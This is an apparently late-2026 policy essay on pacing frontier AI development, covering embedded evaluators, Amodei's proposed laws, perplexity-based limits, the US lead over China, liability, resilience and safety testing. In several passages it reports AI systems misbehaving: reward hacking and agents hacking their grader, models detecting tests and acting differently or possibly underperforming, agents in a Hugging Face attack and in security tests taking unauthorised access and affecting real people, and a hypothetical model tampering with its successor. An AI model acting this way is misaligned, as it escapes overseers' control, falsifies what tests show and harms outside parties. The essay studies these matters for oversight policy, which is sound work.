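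Under Amodei's proposal, every frontier company would first accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would help where the law impeded such agreements. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing. Amodei does not insist on this order, and he expects some steps to be much harder than others.

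Evaluators are a good place to start. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm may race only because it expects its rival to race. An evaluator inside the rival's offices could give the leader reason to expect that the rival won't.

Amodei also hopes that good practice will spread without an agreement, in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies take much more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done this. Amodei admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

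The response to his September essay gives the theory some support. The media scholar Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both reacted favourably. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that on September 12 Altman promised OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-level access. Two months later OpenAI admitted some, but on more restrictive terms than Anthropic's.

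### How embedded evaluators work

Until recently, outside testers usually examined a model only when it was finished and nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. For example, a misaligned model might tamper with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, and testers can't learn this from the model alone. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo, which evaluates AI systems for signs of scheming against their developers, thinks tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

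In October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains what Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to monitor, including how much of its AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

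Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the important evidence that it could not discuss.

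Readers therefore know what METR concluded but cannot check most of the reasoning. This makes pacing harder, because a rival deciding whether to slow down would want much the same evidence that Anthropic has good commercial reasons to hide. An evaluator that both companies trusted could address this by reviewing all the evidence and reporting only whether each company had kept its commitments. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is better placed than most evaluators to do this, if both companies give it enough access.

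In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six has four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.

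| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | METR; other evaluators, such as SecureBio and Accenture, get less | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| What they can see | Roughly what an employee can | What falls within an agreed scope |
| For how long | No fixed end | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| What they can publish | Their findings, subject to redactions but no veto | Their findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |

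Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and notes that it admitted them voluntarily, but he argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September. Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and that Apollo may be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The public at least knows about these limits, because Apollo insisted on the right to explain them.

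The race to the top has therefore led two leading companies to bring in outside evaluators within about two months, which is very fast compared with legislation. However, the evaluators still have more access at one company than at the other.

### Principles for legislation

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei tried to turn voluntary steps into law. He wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation alone, because a single company that broke with the others could put the public at risk, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He proposed five principles, and Anthropic has taken voluntary steps towards them.

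| Principle | What the law would do | Anthropic's voluntary steps |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Writes risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and let the government block training, internal use or release | Works with outside evaluators, who have no legal power to block a model |
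| Embedded evaluators | Require every frontier company to give them roughly employee-like access | Has given METR this access |
| Speed limits | Prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps with a waiting period | Waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones |
| Pacing | Moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Has delayed its next training run from November to January |

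The government's power to block a model goes well beyond the July statement. It would apply even to models that a company uses only internally, where recursive self-improvement would happen. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them secretly or arbitrarily.

The speed limit directly addresses the shrinking time between models. If each new model has to wait before it can help to build the next one, there can't be more than one generation per waiting period. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That would allow four to six generations a year.

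If AI research became fully automatic, the longer wait would significantly limit it, but the shorter one would hardly restrain it. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Even then, a company could keep working with its older models during the wait. The proposed rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements, unless legislators defined the phrase carefully.

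The training delay let Anthropic move staff into security and monitoring, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also held back full internal use of one frontier model. These steps partly answer Giansiracusa's doubt about whether Anthropic wants to slow down at all, but they seem to do little to slow AI as a whole, since Lifland estimates that the training delay gains only a few days.

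Amodei would combine regulation with tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to address the worry that regulation would let China catch up. He would also stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Export controls would lengthen the American lead, and pacing would use up some of it. This makes sense as long as the controls work, but it may be hard to persuade the Chinese government to coordinate on safety while the United States is trying to hold back China's AI companies.

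### A limit based on perplexity

Amodei did not say how to measure the rate of progress that a law would moderate. OpenAI had suggested a measure eight days earlier, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it a text of N tokens that it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

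loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, and that perplexity can therefore serve as a shared measure of general intelligence no matter how much of the research AI does. He expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects that, at that point, current methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well and models will be better at noticing when they are being tested.

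He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. After that, the companies would set another limit, and so on.

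A perplexity limit applies to the result of pretraining, so it would hold however efficiently a company reached that result. This is an important advantage over the cap on training computation in the MIRI draft, which better algorithms would weaken every year. Tenobrus, who works at METR, made a similar point about efficiency in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

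Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the proposal a broader purpose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding, and say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. On this point they are closer than Amodei to supporters of a halt, since their limits might have to stay in place even after researchers had solved alignment.

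But limits that evolve can also be loosened until they no longer constrain anything. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is too harsh on Pachocki, who would tie the first limit to a concrete milestone, but it is a fair warning about the scheme as a whole until companies agree on a number and on who decides whether somebody has met the milestone.

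### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy to game and push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

Loss measures only pretraining, so it does not change when a model improves in later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between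 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on loss would have missed nearly all the progress of those years. It would catch more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

Companies are also hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. If the word is a single token, the loss on it is ln 16, or about 2.77. If the word is four tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, the word still has a probability of 1/16, but the average loss per token is only 0.69. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit.

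By the same arithmetic, a company about to cross the limit could game it by switching to longer tokens, which would raise its loss without making its model less capable. Measuring loss per character would prevent this. But as Kaplan points out, each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the companies would need a common test that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is the most serious, because it suggests that the limit could make AI less safe. A company that could not improve its pretraining any further would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous. There is some reason to agree. Apollo and OpenAI found earlier that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user has asked for. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also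 tried to hack into the grader that was scoring them.

Perplexity could still be one measure among several, as Pachocki proposed. Adding a limit on models' test performance would discourage companies from simply switching to reinforcement learning, though models that recognise tests might underperform in them. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of pacing. Mowshowitz thinks that how a company's own models change over time matters most at first, even if nobody can compare companies. That would suit a limit on each company's rate of improvement better than a fixed ceiling for all of them.

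### Whether companies should set the pace

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Karpf, like David Sacks, suspects Anthropic of this, though Karpf wants tougher regulation. He accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but thinks commercial ambition comes first. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For example, Amodei would have the government require the kind of testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the proposals to change when they get in Anthropic's way.

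Anthropic's record partly supports this charge. It dropped a safety promise in February, its waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends, and it went public in November despite his warnings. But the November principles would also let the government block Anthropic's own models and slow the company down while it is among the leaders. A firm that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to ask for that.

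Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He argues that if Anthropic's funders pay them as much as its engineers earn, they will depend on the industry, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud. He thinks bank supervisors are different because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

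Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

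The companies have tried to deal with some of these problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OpenAI's protocol includes conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are a common remedy when people move between an industry and its overseers. METR was also willing to tell the public how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But none of this lets evaluators compel a company to do anything. Amodei proposes making independent evaluators compulsory by law, which would meet Karpf's main objection if Congress agreed. Until then, Karpf and Gyges are right that evaluators are more like invited guests than bank supervisors.

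Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. The perplexity dispute shows why it matters who writes the rules, even when everyone is sincere. A technical detail such as the length of a token could determine which company reaches the limit first, and only people who work for the companies or have signed agreements with them currently have the figures.

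In the magazine *Noema* in September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public, usually chosen by lottery, hear from experts and deliberate before making recommendations. They would have no shares to protect or election to win. But they would depend on experts, many of whom work in the industry, to explain the technology, and an assembly would take time to organise. Amodei agrees that society must have a say and counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing, but he would leave the decisions to legislators and regulators.

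Other countries have a similar complaint about a plan that democracies write together. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* credits Amodei with accepting that transparency is not enough and that governments should be able to restrain dangerous systems. But it argues that the rest of the world is unlikely to cooperate with a system that a few rich countries design and then present to it, and that democracies weaken their claim to legitimacy when they exclude others. The MIRI draft, with its two-member Executive Council, is open to the same objection. Starting with a small group is still quicker than waiting for everyone.

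## The case against making safety wait for an international agreement

Some officials who want the United States to win the AI race would put controls in place without waiting for a treaty. So would some researchers who doubt that superintelligence is near, and some people who would rather prepare society for dangerous AI than try to prevent it. Their arguments are separate and sometimes conflict. For example, if superintelligence is decades away, it matters much less whether the United States is six months ahead of China.

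Few supporters of a treaty ask anyone to wait for one. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency measures, and Amodei wants companies to act immediately. The dispute is over whether national and voluntary controls would be enough by themselves, and whether a binding deal would do more harm than good.

### Staying ahead of China

A country that leads in AI has some influence over safety everywhere, because other countries use and imitate its products. It can also slow down at a dangerous moment without falling behind. If it signed a deal, it would give up its lead in return for a promise that its rival might secretly break. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a country gains from breaking away only when racing is not very dangerous, so the argument depends on a fairly low estimate of the danger.

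President Trump defended the American position at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19. He said that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. News reports disagree about one word in the speech. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would cover international rules but not American ones. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) gives the word as "robust", which would cover both. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety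 at the meeting.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, warned in June that an "FDA for AI", a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could lose the United States the AI race. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, so "every month counts." A month later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a web programming test, and Sacks used the result to argue again for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

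The result shows that Chinese companies can compete at the frontier, but it is weak evidence about regulation. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus replies that China is closing the gap for other reasons. In June, the federal government had only just set up a voluntary framework for companies to share some advanced models with it. Sacks has a better case if he means the restrictions that followed. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, which is a noticeable part of a lead that may be only a few months.

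### Voluntary commitments and liability

When Amodei and Altman called for pacing in September, Sacks told them to go ahead. He wrote that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to create it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he thought the companies should stop asking for an exemption from competition law, because he said an exemption would let them form a cartel. He also opposed replacing product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, with an approval process. He thought liability and market pressure already disciplined the companies.

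This approach is at least faster than any treaty could be. Just over two weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord has four points and focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that companies can still decide how much oversight they face. This objection is serious because the companies under the most competitive pressure have the most reason to choose weak oversight. Anthropic dropped its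 safety promise in February, which shows that even a company worried about the danger may change its mind when rivals press ahead.

Liability lets a court punish a company even if nobody predicted the right safeguard. Constantin notes that European Union rules will extend strict product liability to standalone software from December 9, so an injured person will not have to prove that the developer was careless.

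But liability works badly for the largest risks. Suppose that releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and that the company is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Courts also act after the harm, which is too late if it is irreversible.

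Sacks's advice to slow down also conflicts with his warning about China. If every month counts, a company that voluntarily stops for three months gives up a third to a half of the lead he described.

### How large the American lead is

Nobody outside the companies can measure the lead directly. Most public estimates compare closed models, which people can use only through a developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are currently Chinese.

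Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out, even though it led the web programming test that worried Sacks.

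Other measures give somewhat longer lags. On Epoch AI's general index of capability, the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74).

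The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag also depends on the test, at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen.

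| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight and closed models on a broad index, December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
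| Sacks, June 2026 | The United States and China | 6–9 months |

The gap between open and closed models is a poor measure of the gap between China and the United States. American companies release open-weight models too. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier in Raschka's comparison, so China is about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models. Chinese companies can also keep their best models closed, or offer a model as a service before releasing its weights. The Next Web reported that Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 12 days before its weights came out. Counting from that date, China's lag was 52 days instead of 64.

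A low score may also be deliberate. According to The Next Web, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse, which reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. A government that wanted a better hacking model could put the material back.

These problems make the American lead look larger than it is, but secrecy may make it look smaller. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lead that matters most for recursive self-improvement is between companies' internal models, and nobody has published a good estimate of it. The available figures support a lead of several months, and none supports a lead of years.

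### Chip controls as a way to gain time

The United States could try to lengthen its lead by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

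The rule could significantly affect some companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Raschka's method gives a rough estimate of how much time that would gain. Suppose each Moonshot model comes out two months behind the frontier, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and the lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With a release every six months, the lag rises to eight months and averages five, while with a release every twelve months, it rises to fourteen and averages eight. The restriction would add about three months to the average lead over Moonshot. It would add more if Moonshot also had to train weaker models, but less if other Chinese companies with enough chips of their own took its place.

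Even then, the controls would add to the competitive lead but not directly to the lead time researchers have for safety work. American companies would keep building more capable models just as quickly, so dangerous systems would arrive no later unless the companies used their extra months to slow down. Trump's policy is to hold China back and let American companies set their own pace, so that choice would be theirs.

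### What a lead of months can buy

Supporters of a treaty reply that a lead of months allows only months of safety work. The control in the earlier worked example would take 18 months to build, twice the longest lead Sacks claimed (nine months) and six times the lead Raschka measured (three months). If AI did most of the design and testing, the same control might take 7.2 months, which would fit within the nine-month lead but not the three-month one.

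Racing could also shorten the lead before anyone used it. Suppose the leading company is one generation ahead of a rival and a new generation takes six months. If AI labour cuts that to three months for both companies, the leader is still one generation ahead, but its lead falls from six months to three. The lead might also shrink if a rival stole the leader's model weights or trained on its models' answers.

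People who favour staying ahead can fairly answer that a lead of a few months is better than none. Alexander's fallback, in which safety-minded companies pause together just before superintelligence, would be impossible if they were behind. A lead might also improve America's position in negotiations. But a company that intends to use its lead for safety has to recognise when to stop and then do it, perhaps while investors and the military urge it to continue. Sacks has asked the companies to make that decision voluntarily. Without a binding rule, a lead lets them slow down but gives them little reason to.

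### Doubts about the deadline

There is more time to build controls if advanced AI is not coming soon. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Other critics, including Giansiracusa, suspect the motives of companies that warn about their own products. But a company can have a selfish reason to give a correct warning, so it is more useful to ask what could slow AI down.

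The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known answer in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly but over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the useful products that companies build with those methods, and the slow process in which people adopt the products and reorganise their work. Factory owners, for example, gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around electricity.

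Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and other organisations where mistakes can do serious harm to adopt AI especially slowly. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends partly on the access people give it. People could therefore keep control of a very capable system by monitoring it, limiting its permissions and making sure they can shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research will escape such delays, because researchers learn a lot from using a technology in the real world, and faster computers don't speed up that learning.

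Some evidence from 2026 fits this account, including the backlog of AI-written code at Anthropic and Epoch AI's analysis of research steps that must be done in order.

Slow adoption in other industries does little to limit recursive self-improvement, because AI companies adopt their own products very quickly, as Anthropic has done with AI-written code. A company can use a new model to improve the next one long before any hospital has bought it.

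The attack on Hugging Face also weakens the distinction between capability and power, because OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation, a kind of control they recommend, might have stopped them. But isolation works only if engineers build strong enough barriers before models learn to get past them, which is again a problem of lead time.

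The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until developers built strong artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, but that such AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company.

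*AI as Normal Technology* is therefore most persuasive about jobs, public services and other effects that depend on widespread adoption, where governments probably have years to adjust. It is much less reassuring about AI research inside companies or about attackers, who don't need a cautious institution's permission. Uncertainty about the deadline is a good reason to avoid measures that would sacrifice a great deal if it turned out to be far away, such as a halt lasting decades, but not to delay measures that sacrifice less. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help whether or not they are right.

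### Building resilience

The policy they favour most is resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm. A country can patch its software, prepare for pandemics and strengthen its institutions without a rival's agreement. These defences would also help against threats unrelated to AI.

Resilience does not rely on every model behaving well. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to distinguish marketing from phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into giving away passwords. An email provider is better placed to block the attack because it can see who is sending the message and to how many people. Its filter also works against messages written by foreign models and by models whose developers never signed an agreement.

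Some people also conclude that powerful models should be widely available. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in July that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Huang has a commercial interest, since people who run open models need chips, but defenders do benefit from using a good model on private code. Attackers can also download the same model and remove its safeguards, so whether openness helps depends largely on whether defenders or attackers can act faster.

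In software, publishing a fix can sometimes help attackers. When programmers fix a flaw in an open-source program such as the Firefox browser, the corrected code may be public before users receive the update. An attacker can compare the old and new code, identify the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Patching is still worthwhile, but developers will have to deliver fixes much sooner after publishing them.

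The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a head start. If Barry's estimate holds, organisations with access to the best closed models have about six months to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that is equally good at finding them. Suppose, for illustration, that they take two months to find the flaws, one month to write and test the fixes, and two months to get most users to install them. They would finish with a month to spare, but a hospital that updates its equipment once a year could remain exposed for many months after attackers had caught up. The real head start could also be shorter, because attackers might steal a closed model or gain access to one.

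In biosecurity, companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can monitor sewage for new diseases, stockpile protective equipment and prepare factories to make vaccines quickly. A country can do most of this without agreement from others. Screening orders is an exception, because someone refused by one supplier could try another in a country that does not require checks. Even countries that disagree about superintelligence might cooperate on screening.

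| Risk | What a country can do by itself | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using widely available models | Patch faster, isolate critical systems and give defenders better tools | New flaws, and old equipment that nobody can update |
| Engineered pathogens | Screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks early and stockpile protection | Foreign suppliers that do not screen, and the first weeks of an outbreak |
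| Fraud and job losses | Check identities better, retrain workers and expand unemployment insurance | Changes that come faster than institutions can adapt |
| A misaligned model inside an AI company | Secure the networks and computers it might attack | Tampering with its successors where outsiders cannot see it |
| A small group in control of superintelligence | Strengthen courts, elections and control of the military | A group that no longer needs anyone's cooperation |
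| A superintelligence that nobody can control | Very little | Nearly all of the danger |

Resilience works best when many people have access to similar technology, attacks are survivable and defenders can learn from each one. It works much less well against a system far more capable than everyone trying to stop it. Ordinary defences might still delay such a system, or give people earlier warning while AI was weaker, but a country could not count on recovering from its mistakes. This is why Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AI reaches that point, and patching cannot address their concern.

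Resilience can also conflict with pacing by a single country. If the leading American companies slowed down while developers of open-weight models continued, those developers would catch up and defenders would lose some of their head start. The American companies could make up for this by letting defenders use new models well before the public. Otherwise, the slowdown would give the companies more time for alignment work but leave less time for the people fixing hospitals' software.

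## Whether more time produces better controls

Extra time improves a control only if somebody uses it for work that adding people or AI agents could not speed up. Most parts of a control regime involve both this kind of work and work that a company could pay to speed up.

### Testing models and studying their failures

Developers test a model before release to learn what it can do and how it behaves when it could cause harm. Such tests soon become too easy. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for METR to find one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. More staff could write those tasks, and AI agents could help,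 so spending more money can save much of the calendar time. However, task writers can't be sure a task is hard enough until they can try it on the new model.

AI labour has helped a great deal with studying failures. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It had found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this quick search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then ran a simple scan over about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. This larger search found no other case as serious.

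Understanding a failure takes longer than finding it. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a test and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared 80 days later, when customers were already using a newer model. Even then, Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), either training had improved them or they had detected the test. Reading more transcripts may not settle the question. Researchers need a reliable way to tell when a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test.

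Fixing a fault may take several rounds of retraining, as in the bumpers method. Agents can write the code, and more chips can shorten a training run, but researchers have to finish one attempt before they can learn from it. Extra time allows more attempts, though researchers need to hold back some tests to check that the model has not just learned to pass the others.

### Evaluators, security and laws

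Training evaluators is harder to speed up. A good evaluator has usually seen several generations of models fail, and no one can gain that experience in a month, even for a high salary. Companies could lend their experts, but those experts would be judging their employers or former colleagues.

The field also has few established methods to teach. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that people are discussing audits before companies have made any clear claims to audit. AI systems could help evaluators read evidence, but the most capable ones come from the companies being evaluated.

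Adding staff helps much more with security. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. OpenAI introduced tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Both companies made these changes within months. Protecting a data centre against a foreign intelligence service would take longer, because builders might have to alter the site and security officers would have to vet everyone who works there.

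Legislation depends most on calendar time. AI can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to hear from the people it affects, bargain over it and vote. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. The Democrats won that majority in November, but the new Congress does not meet until January, and hiring more staff would not change that date.

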